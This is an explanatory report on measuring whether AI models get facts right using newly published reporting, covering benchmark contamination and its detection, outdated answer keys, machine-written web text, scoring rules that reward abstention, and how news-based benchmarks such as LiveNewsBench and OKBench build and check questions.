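# Newly published reporting, court records and field data as a test of whether AI models get facts right

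## Why is it hard to test a model on facts it has not already seen?

A language model is a program that answers questions by predicting text, a word or part of a word at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large body of existing writing. Factuality is whether what a model states is true. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, which is a set of questions with an answer key, or ground truth, of recorded correct answers. In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory, without documents or web access, and its score is the share of its answers that match the key.

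A model's test score is informative only if the model has not already seen the questions and answers. Most benchmarks are public and available on the web, where developers also collect training text. Developers usually state a training cutoff, the date after which the training data contains nothing, so a question about a later event should be new to the model. Organisers of live benchmarks therefore replace their questions periodically with new ones, though these can leak too. The safest basis for such questions is a primary source, the first record of a fact, such as a reporter's own interview, a court order or an instrument reading.

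### How the answers get into the training data

Contamination is a model's exposure, before or during a test, to the test's questions, its answers or information that determines the answers. *TripleFact* (Xu and Yan, 2025), a study of how well models recognise fake news, also defines contamination broadly, counting related context and task-specific patterns as well as the test items themselves.

The simplest way for a model to see test questions in advance is for its training data to contain exact copies of them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found that one of the training sets contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores, and has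 since fixed the error. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an earlier observation that some models can recreate a benchmark's questions when given only its name.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that even after developers delete exact copies of test items, paraphrases, fragments of solutions, forum discussions and practice material from other models can still point to the right answer. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the filters that developers have described for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the reworded duplicates they had found. They then trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of multistep reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the untouched half. The score on a related test stayed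 flat, but that test was a weak control because Olmo 3 does little better than guessing on it. At the rate of duplication they estimated for real training data, 4 items in 10,000, reworded duplicates still added 10 to 11 points on the untouched items. These experiments concern reasoning and code, so the effects may differ in size for questions of fact.

It is hard to test a model on unseen facts because the answer to a factual question rarely appears only in the test. A model that was never trained on the question "Which country has the largest population?" has still seen the answer in many other texts. Xu and Yan consider tests on news claims especially vulnerable, because a model trained on news archives may recognise a debunked conspiracy theory and label it false without weighing any evidence. Recalling widely repeated facts is what a general knowledge test is meant to measure, but it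 is a problem when the score is supposed to show how a model handles a claim that nobody has checked yet.

A small invented case shows how exposure raises a score without raising ability. Take 100 questions, of which a model can answer 60 unaided. Now put 20 of the 100, with their answers, into its training data. The model would have got about 12 of those 20 right anyway. It now gets all 20, and its score goes from 60 to 68. More generally, let *a* be the share of questions the model can answer unaided, *c* the share exposed, and *r* the chance that it recalls an exposed answer it would otherwise have missed. The expected score is then

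*a* + *c* · *r* · (1 − *a*).

The model still scores 60 on 100 new questions of the same difficulty. Another model that had no exposure to the old test and can answer 65 unaided is better, but it scores lower than the first model on the old test.

### Looking for contamination

Auditors have two main ways to check whether a model has already seen a test question. One is to break the question into short runs of words, called n-grams, and search the training data for them. As *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) points out, this requires the training data, and the makers of closed models keep theirs private. The other is to measure the probability the model assigns to each word of a passage, which tends to be higher if the model trained on that passage. Perplexity summarises these probabilities over the whole passage, while Min-k% uses only the least probable words, on the reasoning that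 even these will have fairly high probabilities if the model has seen the passage before. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) notes that the interfaces to leading commercial models expose few or none of these probabilities. The paper's own method needs only the model's output. It asks the model for the next word twice, once with similar documents placed before the text, because the extra context tends to help with new text and interfere with memorised text. On 11 open models, the method scored 0.95 at separating seen from unseen collections, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the paper calls its results on commercial models mainly exploratory.

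Even with access to the probabilities, tests of whether a model was trained on a benchmark are often wrong. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three leading detection methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. With one method, differences between two parts of a benchmark produced false signs of training. Another needed far more text than a typical benchmark contains. They conclude that statistical detection cannot yet replace disclosure of the training data.

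A verdict of "no evidence" is particularly hard to read. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show that an audit may find nothing because the test is clean or because the audit is too weak. They give a rough formula for the smallest exposed share of a benchmark that an audit will catch four times in five, at a 5% rate of false alarms:

2.486 / (*e* · √*m*).

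Here *m* is the number of questions and *e* is the gap between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. With 500 questions and *e* at 0.5, the formula gives about 22%. By the same approximation, if the model had trained on a tenth of that test, the audit would miss it about 70% of the time. The formula is only a first approximation, and it proved unreliable for small samples in their own trials.

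### When the answer key goes out of date

Contamination makes a model look better than it is, but a fixed benchmark can also make a model look worse as its answers go out of date. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, still gives China as the world's most populous country, so it marks the correct answer, "India", as wrong.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in five widely used factuality benchmarks and tested eight models on them. Their paper, *When Benchmarks Age*, was written for EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. The researchers first picked out the questions with checkable answers that can change over time. On 18 and 19 July 2025, they searched the web for the current answers and compared them with the benchmarks' answer keys. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

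| Benchmark | Year | Questions | Time-sensitive | Out of date, among time-sensitive | Out of date, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 3,270 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 7,830 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

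The figures of 24% to 64% apply only to the time-sensitive questions. Across whole tests, the stale share is about 1% to 9%. Some of that is probably search error, since human checkers judged the retrieved answers correct in only 89.5% of a sample of 105.

Jiang and colleagues found that models were marked wrong for giving the current answer on 7.6% to 24.1% of time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. The largest effect on a whole test was for GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA, where it works out at about 4.5% of all questions. That is enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores, but not enough to make a poor model look good. The eight models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and most are small. Newer models may well lose more marks this way, because they have had more chance to learn the current answers.

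BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and these stale passages shifted the models' answers further towards the outdated key. Without the passages, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that matched present facts was 2.7 percentage points higher than the share that matched the key. With the passages, it was 12.2 points lower.

Ageing and contamination together reward a false answer, because a model that has memorised the old key is marked correct for answering "China". New questions with new answers would fix both problems, provided that their source material is also new.

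### How much recent text is machine-written

A recent date on a web page used to be fair evidence that the material was new. It is weaker evidence now because language models write a large share of recent pages. Four counts from 2026 give some idea of how large.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study from August, drew 10,000 English pages from the July 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of them, and on 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the 2026 samples, the share was only about 1% on .gov and .edu addresses. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages from the Internet Archive by the month the Archive first saved them.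 *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from the marketing agency Graphite, counted only articles and listicles. The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covered 5.1 million pages in many languages.

| Count | Pages it covers | Date | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, any age | July 2026 | 10% |
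| Pew Research Center | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly archived | mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles | early 2026 | 49.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, any age | August 2026 | about 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, any age | August 2026 | 32.8% |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what each team counted. ChatGPT cannot have written a page from 2015, so any sample that includes old pages gives a lower figure than a sample of new ones. Articles and listicles are easy for a model to produce and useful for attracting search traffic, which probably explains why Graphite's share is the highest. The teams also defined AI text differently. Graphite required that most of an article be machine-written or machine-assisted, whereas Dolezal and colleagues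 included pages with AI assistance and Visokay and colleagues included AI-edited text. Pew's 35% is also limited because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset of the web.

The gap between 10% and 32.8% for English pages is harder to explain, since both counts used Common Crawl and the same open detector, a month apart. Part of it is correction for error. Pew reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues estimated how many machine-written pages it missed and how many human ones it wrongly flagged. If *q* is the flagged share, *f* the rate of false alarms and *s* the share of machine text that the detector catches, the true share is roughly

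(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Pew's 10% becomes about 13% after correcting for a false-alarm rate of 1% and a catch rate of 72%, which is what Visokay and colleagues measured for this detector on one English test set. That leaves most of the gap unexplained. The rest presumably comes from the thresholds, the choice of eligible pages (Visokay and colleagues dropped those with under 500 characters of text) and how the detector behaves on real web pages.

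That behaviour varies a good deal. On pages from before 2022, when nearly every flag must be a false alarm, Visokay and colleagues found that the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates caused them. On non-English test texts, the detector caught only 36% of the machine writing. Graphite reports average error rates below 2% for each of its three detectors, but it measured misses only on articles straight from a model, not on drafts that a person had rewritten. The two figures of 35% are also weaker confirmation of each other than they seem, because they refer to different periods and both rely on detectors from one company, Pangram.

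### What a recent date no longer shows

Unless someone supplies newer material, a language model writes from what it learned before its training cutoff. A page it writes and dates November 2026 can therefore contain only information that was in print years earlier. Graphite produced thousands of new texts on old subject matter while checking its detectors. It took articles published before November 2022, had GPT-5 summarise each in 100 words, and had three models each write 2,000 articles from the summaries.

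A page published after a model's training cutoff may only reword older material, so the answer to a question based on it may already have been in the model's training data. A question writer who relies on the date would wrongly treat that question as unseen. Paraphrase can therefore contaminate the supply of new questions as well as the training data. The page may also repeat an error that language models commonly make. If that error ends up in the answer key, a model that makes the same error gains a mark and a model that answers correctly loses one. Checking the fact against other recent pages gives less protection than it used to, because several pages that agree may all be rewordings of one source.

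This argument does not depend on AI text being less accurate than human text, and the evidence does not show that it is. Dolezal and colleagues had people check factual claims from their monthly samples and found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of false claims (a correlation of −0.19, with a p-value of 0.27). With only 33 months of data, they could have missed a modest effect. They also found that AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, by their measure. This is consistent with the same material being constantly reworded, though similar meaning does not prove that the pages repeat the same facts.

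The share of AI text also differs from the share of useless pages. A reporter may use a model to tidy up notes from an interview that morning, and people rewrote old stories under new dates long before ChatGPT. Even the kinds of site that publish first records carry some machine writing. Newspapers have some, and Visokay and colleagues put the share at about 6% on .gov and .edu pages, well above Pew's 1%. A question writer therefore has to trace each fact to the interview, court order or instrument reading that first recorded it, and use that date rather than rely on the page's date or the type of site.

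## What can a question about a new fact measure?

Suppose a question writer has traced a fact to its first record, and that record is newer than anything in a model's training data. The model cannot have learned the answer, as the writer intended, so the question cannot test what the model remembers.

A question about a new fact can still test other abilities, depending on what information the model has. Researchers can give the model only the question, provide the source text, allow a web search, or ask before the event happens.

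### One council vote, four tests

In an invented example, the nine councillors of a town called Marlow Ferry vote 6 to 3 on 17 November 2026 to close its swimming pool. A local reporter in the room records the count, and the article appears the next morning. The question is "By what vote did the council decide to close the pool?"

A model trained before that date cannot have learned the count, so in a closed-book test it should abstain, which means answering that it does not know. If it answers "5 to 4" or "6 to 3", it has made the number up, even though 6 to 3 is correct. With all nine councillors voting, a motion can pass by only five possible counts, from 5–4 to 9–0, so a random guess among them is right 20% of the time. The test measures whether a model abstains or invents an answer, and counting right answers is a poor way to score that.

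In a supplied-document test, the researcher puts the reporter's article in the prompt, and the model should answer "6 to 3". This measures whether the model reports a text faithfully, which is different from whether its answer is true. If the reporter miscounted and wrote "7 to 2", a faithful model repeats the mistake, and an answer key taken from the same article marks it correct. Researchers can make the test harder by asking for something the article leaves out, such as how a particular councillor voted. The model should then reply that the answer is not in the text.

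In an open-web test, the model may search the internet first. It might find the reporter's article, the council's minutes and a rewritten story on another site that gives the count as 6 to 2. To answer well, the model must decide to search, choose search terms, read the results and prefer the better source. LiveNewsBench, a live benchmark built on recent news, is a test of this kind. The score measures the model and its search engine together, and researchers can't tell which step caused a wrong answer unless they also record the searches.

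The last test takes place before the vote. On 10 November, the researcher asks how likely the council is to close the pool, and the model answers 70%. No record of the outcome exists yet, so it cannot have leaked to the model. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the council votes to close the pool, the model scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% would score 0.25. One result means very little, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time, so a forecasting test needs many questions. These can be about news events or the next release of an official statistic.

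Forecasting is also different from factuality, because a forecast of 70% is neither true nor false when the model makes it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in *OKBench* that forecasting is a poor test of search, because often no document contains the answer.

### A score that makes abstention worth something

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can't lower a model's score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses a stranger's birthday as an example. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. The post summarises a paper of the same name, in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under this marking, however unsure the model is. They checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining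 and the tenth gave only partial credit.

Their remedy is to state a required confidence, *t*, in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, its average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t* / (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*).

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model gains by answering only when it is more likely to be right than the question requires.

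A wrong answer loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at *t* = 0.75 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. At *t* = 0.75, a model that always guesses the council vote and is right 20% of the time averages 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, while a model that always abstains averages 0. Under ordinary marking, the guesser would score 20% and the abstainer 0%. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, although its own formula gives 3. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version published in *Nature*, has the right figure.

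Penalties for wrong answers are much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues mention earlier versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams, and the *Nature* version cites a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. Kalai and colleagues add the idea that a test should state the penalty before the model answers. Otherwise, a model that guesses more often does best under a low penalty and one that declines to answer more often does best under a high penalty, so there is no fair way to rank them.

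*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a closed-book benchmark of short factual questions. OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its models, and the last two columns below show the rule applied to those results.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score at *t* = 0.5 | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
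| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | −0.04 | −0.56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | −0.51 | −2.01 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. It falls behind as soon as a wrong answer costs more than about 0.04 points.

Neither model was told of any penalty in that test, and instructions make a large difference. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on the same benchmark with and without a note that only right answers would count. With the note, its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, higher than the 20.2% that o4-mini scored with the same note. The abstention rate reflects the prompt as well as the model's knowledge, so a score is hard to interpret without the exact instructions.

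However, including the marking scheme in the prompt did not make models abstain often enough. In February 2026, the same team tested this with the SimpleQA questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the required confidence rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still averaged below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

Under this rule, a model in a closed-book test can hardly score above zero on new facts, and a program that replies "I don't know" to everything gets close to the best achievable score. The test therefore needs to mix new questions with others that the model should be able to answer, so that a model that refuses everything scores lower than one that answers what it knows.

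### When do models choose to search?

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, October 2026) uses such a mixture to examine searching as well as abstention. It has 400 multiple-choice questions, written with the help of GPT-4o-mini. Half concern facts from news articles dated 17 or 18 November 2025, after the models' stated training cutoffs, such as which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in Delhi. The other half are generic, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question has four possible answers and a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer".

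Five commercial models answered the questions twice, once from memory and once with their own company's web search available. With search, a model should look up the new facts and answer the generic questions directly. Without it, a model should abstain on the new facts. The last three columns of the table cover only the new facts.

| Model | Searched: new facts | Searched: generic | Right, search available | Abstained, from memory | Right, from memory |
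|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 1% | 83% | 50% | 37% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% | 83% | 70% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64% | 11% | 26% | 77% | 19% |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 0% | 42% | 43% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | unknown | unknown | 59% | 59% | 32% |

Every model answered at least 98.5% of the generic questions correctly from memory. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched almost exactly when they should have. Mistral Small did not. It looked up only 39 of the 191 new facts, and got 38 of those right. On the other 152, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, although it could have searched. Abstaining when information is missing and searching for it are evidently separate behaviors, and a closed-book test measures only the first.

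The wording of the questions prompted some of the models' correct decisions to search. About 58% of the new questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", compared with only one of the 200 generic questions. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the new questions with such a cue and 82% of those without. Grok 4 Fast searched on 99% and 77%, and Mistral Small on 34% and 2%. A question writer who dates every new question and none of the old ones will therefore overestimate how well models recognise the limits of their knowledge.

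A different problem with the closed-book results is that many of the answers must have been possible to work out. When the models did answer a new question from memory, they were right 69% to 79% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The price in rupees points to gold, and in a question about when a company's shares had peaked, the right answer was the latest of the four dates. At *t* = 0.75, the abstention rule would give the five models scores between −0.14 and 0.04, about what they would have scored by not answering. That is much better than the blind guesser's −2.2, partly because the models were cautious and partly because the questions were guessable.

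Pathirage and Srijomkwan acknowledge other faults. No person checked the questions. Some refer to "the article" without naming it, and at least one answer rests on an impossible date (a Sunday that was a Tuesday). Such faults may explain why GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched and then abstained on about 12% of the new facts. Most of the models were told to search only for current or obscure information, but GPT-5 mini did not receive this instruction because of a coding error. The software recorded a search for every Gemini response, whether or not Gemini had searched, and Claude's search results may not always have reached its final answer. The contrast between Mistral Small and the two selective searchers is too large for these faults to explain, though it describes cheaper models from 2025 under one set of prompts.

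### The same news with and without the article

Li and colleagues tested reading and retrieval on a larger set of questions. Their automated system, OKBench, collects the past day's articles from about 30 news outlets, then uses GPT-4.1 to write multiple-choice questions from them and discard the unclear ones. A day's questions cost about $4. They gave 26 models the 2,350 questions from 22 March 2025, first from memory and then with the source article in the prompt.

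The researchers also tested 19 of the models with retrieval, in which a search program picks passages from a collection of recent news and adds them to the prompt. This is a simplified open-web test, because the collection is fixed and the search runs automatically, without the model having to start it. They also repeated the memory and article tests without the answer options. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size.

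| Model | Memory, four options | Memory, no options | Three retrieved passages, four options | Source article, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.6% | 2.8% | 47.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.9% | 5.2% | 87.8% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 16.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 17.7% | not tested | 96.6% |

GPT-4o scored 60% from memory on multiple-choice questions about facts less than a day old, but only 17.7% without the options. Open answers were marked more strictly, since they had to match the article's wording. That explains little of the drop, because removing the options lowered GPT-4o's score by only about 5 points when the article was in the prompt. Multiple choice is therefore a bad format for a closed-book test of new facts, at least without an option to abstain.

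Even 17.7% is high for facts a model cannot know, but some of the questions were not new. Graduate students checked 200 questions from the system and judged 92% to be clear but only 66% to be both clear and new. One rejected question was when the boxer George Foreman was born. The students often disagreed about what counted as new, so the 66% is approximate.

Counting only right answers also fails to separate wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer. When answering from memory, OpenAI's o1-mini got 32% right and its successor o3-mini got 55%, though both scored above 96% when given the article. o1-mini may have had less background knowledge or declined to guess more often, but the published scores don't show which.

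With the article in the prompt, almost all the differences between models disappeared. Every model with 1.5 billion parameters or more scored above 90%, and only the three smallest, with 1 billion or fewer, struggled. In early 2025, asking for one fact stated plainly in a supplied document was too easy to separate most models. Tests of this kind need harder questions, such as ones the document doesn't answer.

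In the retrieval test, the search method mattered more than the size of the model. Qwen2.5 3B scored 92.2% with BM25, which ranks articles by the words they share with the question. The 72B version scored 85.0% with DPR, which compares numerical summaries of the meaning of the question and of each article. Anyone comparing two models on open-web questions needs to know whether they used the same search engine.

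The news was also easy to find. BM25 put the source article among its first three results for only 69% of questions, yet Llama 3.3 70B scored 95%. It would have scored about 84% if it had guessed from memory whenever those results lacked the source article. Most likely, other articles in the collection reported the same facts. A small-town vote that only one reporter covered would be a harder test of search than the day's main headlines.

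### The older knowledge that new questions miss

None of these tests measures how accurately a model recalls older facts. A model may correctly abstain on a question about last week's council vote, read the article about it without error, and still give the wrong year for a treaty signed in 1974. People rely on that recall whenever a model answers without searching, as GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did on 99% of the generic questions.

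Models differ a great deal in how much older knowledge they have, which SimpleQA tests directly. Its questions must have been answerable by 2023 and its answers must not change over time, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a survey and benchmark of model errors. When Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA in February 2026 with no marking scheme in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of the questions right, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each got 49%, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 37%.

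News questions shrink such differences. Li and colleagues compared their results with MMLU-Pro, an older benchmark that draws heavily on learned knowledge. Between the 1B and 27B versions of Google's Gemma 3, accuracy rose by 53 percentage points on MMLU-Pro but by only 23 when the models answered questions about the day's news from memory. Part of this contrast comes from the format, because MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options, which lowers the score from guessing and leaves more room to improve. MMLU-Pro also requires reasoning, so it is not a pure measure of stored facts either.

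A theoretical result by Kalai and colleagues gives a reason to test old facts separately. They show that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a model that has finished only its first stage of training should have an error rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appeared only once in its data. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Later training can turn some of those errors into abstentions. Researchers need to ask about facts that appeared once, a few times and very often to measure how many, and new facts have not appeared at all. Questions about new facts can also show only whether a model abstains when its confidence should be low, not whether it is right when its confidence is high, and the abstention rule is meant to check both.

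A test of older knowledge has to use facts that were in the training data, so researchers cannot prevent contamination by choosing new facts. They can reduce it by writing new questions about old facts and keeping the questions private. SimpleQA's questions and answers have been public since 2024, which may have raised some of the scores above.

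## How is newly published reporting turned into test questions?

Two early projects kept their tests current in different ways. In 2022, Jungo Kasai, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues launched RealTimeQA, which released about 30 new multiple-choice questions a week. They took the questions from news quizzes by CNN, USA Today and The Week, so they could use only as many as the quiz editors wrote. In 2023, Tu Vu, Mohit Iyyer and colleagues released FreshQA, a fixed set of 600 questions whose answers they regularly update. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put the best early scores on tests of this kind at roughly 70% to 80% for models with retrieval.

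A fixed list of questions gets easier as newer models learn the answers. Without web access, Gemini 3 Pro got 74.3% of FreshQA right and GPT-5.2 got 72.2%. These scores are high partly by design, because FreshQA includes facts that never change. But on the 154 questions about fast-changing facts, both models got about 47% right from memory.

Those results come from *LiveNewsBench*, a benchmark that researchers at Columbia University released in February 2026. A language model writes the questions from recent news, so the team can replace the whole set without waiting for quiz editors. OKBench also automates the writing, but LiveNewsBench questions are meant to take several searches to answer.

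### From a news event to a question

LiveNewsBench starts with Wikipedia's archive of current events, where volunteers briefly summarize each day's news events. A model turns each summary into a search query. The search covers only about 100 news outlets and a 14-day window, and the model then drops any articles about other events, leaving about 5.3 articles per event on average. The permitted outlets include Reuters and the BBC, but also Breitbart and the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, so errors from unreliable sources can end up in the answer key.

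The model then reads the articles and writes one question with a short factual answer. The question has to make sense to someone who has not seen the articles, so it can't contain phrases such as "according to the CNN article". If there are several articles, it has to combine facts from more than one. Neither a single web search nor knowledge from before April 2025 should be enough to answer it. The instructions also forbid facts that may change, such as the number of victims of a disaster. If the articles don't support a good question, the model may skip the event.

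Two automatic checks follow. In one, the model answers the question from the articles without seeing the draft answer, and the pipeline discards the question if the two answers disagree. In the other, the model compares the question with the written rules and with examples of good and bad questions. The first check rejected about 15% of the questions and the second about 19%.

Finally, people reviewed some of the remaining questions and accepted 200 as a verified set. The reviewers agreed with each other 92% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the questions each reviewer accepted. Two reviewers who each accepted 95% of questions at random would agree about 90% of the time.

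Another model, GPT-4.1, marks the answers by comparing them with the key. Searching each response for the exact words of the key is simpler but much too strict. Braintrust, a company that sells software for testing AI systems, tried both methods on LiveNewsBench questions and got different results for 35.5% of answers. In almost all of these cases, exact matching rejected an answer that the marking model accepted.

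### One article, three questions

Here is a short invented article:

> Engineers closed the Kelso Point bridge on 12 November 2026 after Dana Whitlock, a diver with the survey firm Tarn & Lowe, found a crack in the fourth of its nine piers. Divers have yet to examine the others. The bridge opened in 1971.

Suppose the search finds only this article, so the question does not have to combine sources. LiveNewsBench would keep only one question per event, but three drafts show how the checks work.

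The first draft of the question is "How many piers of the Kelso Point bridge were undamaged when it closed in November 2026?", with the answer "eight". The model got eight by subtracting the one pier known to be damaged from the total of nine. When it answers again from the article, it should notice that divers have not examined the other piers and reply that the article doesn't give enough information to answer. The two answers would then differ, so the pipeline would discard the question.

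Another draft question is "In what year did the Kelso Point bridge open?" It passes the answer check because the answer, 1971, is correct and the article supports it, but it fails the check against the rules because the fact was public long before the article appeared and a model could have learned it in training.

The accepted question is "Which firm employed the diver whose discovery closed the Kelso Point bridge in November 2026?" It makes sense without the article, and the answer, Tarn & Lowe, is hard to guess and unlikely to change. A model with web access has to find out who the diver was and then where she worked, although one good article would supply both facts.

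### How well did models do?

The Columbia team tested models on the 200 verified questions, first from memory and then with up to five searches and five page visits. They also ran six models with search on the full test set, which includes the verified questions.

| Model | From memory, verified set | With search, verified set | With search, full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
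| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0% | 72.5% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% | 65.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% | 45.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% | 26.3% |

Among the systems tested with search, scores ranged from 11% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B to 90% for GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's own search tool. The 90% score means that at most about a tenth of the verified answers in the answer key can be wrong, unless GPT-5.2 made the same mistakes as the model that wrote the questions.

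The six models rank in the same order on both sets, so the unverified questions are good enough to compare models whose scores are far apart. Some unverified answers could still be wrong without changing that order, because an error in the answer key lowers every accurate model's score equally. The verified set has only 200 questions, which gives a score near 80% a margin of error of more than 5 points. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5's 82% and DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking's 84.5% is therefore too small to tell the two models apart.

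The search scores depend heavily on the software around the model. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote its search commands in the wrong format on 44% of questions, which probably explains much of its low score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with the team's search software but 40% with Anthropic's search tool. When the team raised the limit from five searches to seven, Claude's score fell from 82% to 67%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 60.5% to 74.5%.

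Many of the questions were also easier to look up than the rules allowed. With only one search, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 each got 62.5% right.

### Questions a model can guess

When answering from memory, models got some questions right by reasoning. One question was which US agency had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock where drug smugglers were said to load their boats. GPT-5.2 and several other leading models correctly answered the CIA. Few agencies could plausibly have carried out such a strike, and the CIA has a long history of covert operations abroad, so a model that knew nothing about the event could still work out the answer.

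The rules forbid questions like this one, but the check did not catch it. A pipeline could give each draft question to several models without web access and discard any that they answer correctly. However, this would make the test harder for the models used as filters than for other models. The Columbia team did not filter LiveNewsBench this way.

Obscure facts, such as the diver's employer, are also hard to guess because a model has almost nothing to reason from. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), another test of models that search, uses recent and little-known facts, and models without web access get less than 2% of its questions right.

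### Newer models on the same questions

The leading models in the February results are now old. Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (August 2026) gives results for four newer models. It used You.com's search service and LiveNewsBench questions about events from May to December 2025.

| Model | From memory | With You.com search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1% | 80.7% |
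| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.7% | 79.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.8% | 79.2% |

The four models score within 6 points of each other when they use the same search service, but 48 points apart when they answer from memory. Without searching, GPT-5.6 Terra got 64% of the questions about May 2025 right but only 34% of those about December, most likely because its training data included more reporting on the earlier events. By the summer of 2026, these questions no longer measured only search for that model, because it could answer many of them from memory.

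Braintrust reports 1,329 questions, of which 1,129 are distinct. The difference of 200 matches the number of verified questions, so those probably appear twice. This would have little effect on the averages.

The same test revealed a probable error in the answer key. One question asks how many more seats the party Forum for Democracy won in the 2025 Dutch election than in 2023. Every setup found that the party had gone from three seats to seven, a gain of four, but the gain listed in the key is three. The writer model may have used an article published before the count was complete. Braintrust also notes that the questions about disasters often concern casualty figures that changed as the story developed, even though the rules expressly forbid such questions.

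These faults got through partly because one model both wrote the questions and checked them. If it misreads a sentence while writing a question, it may well misread that sentence again while checking. It may also misjudge which questions other models can guess. Because both checks use the articles already collected, neither can reveal that an article is wrong.

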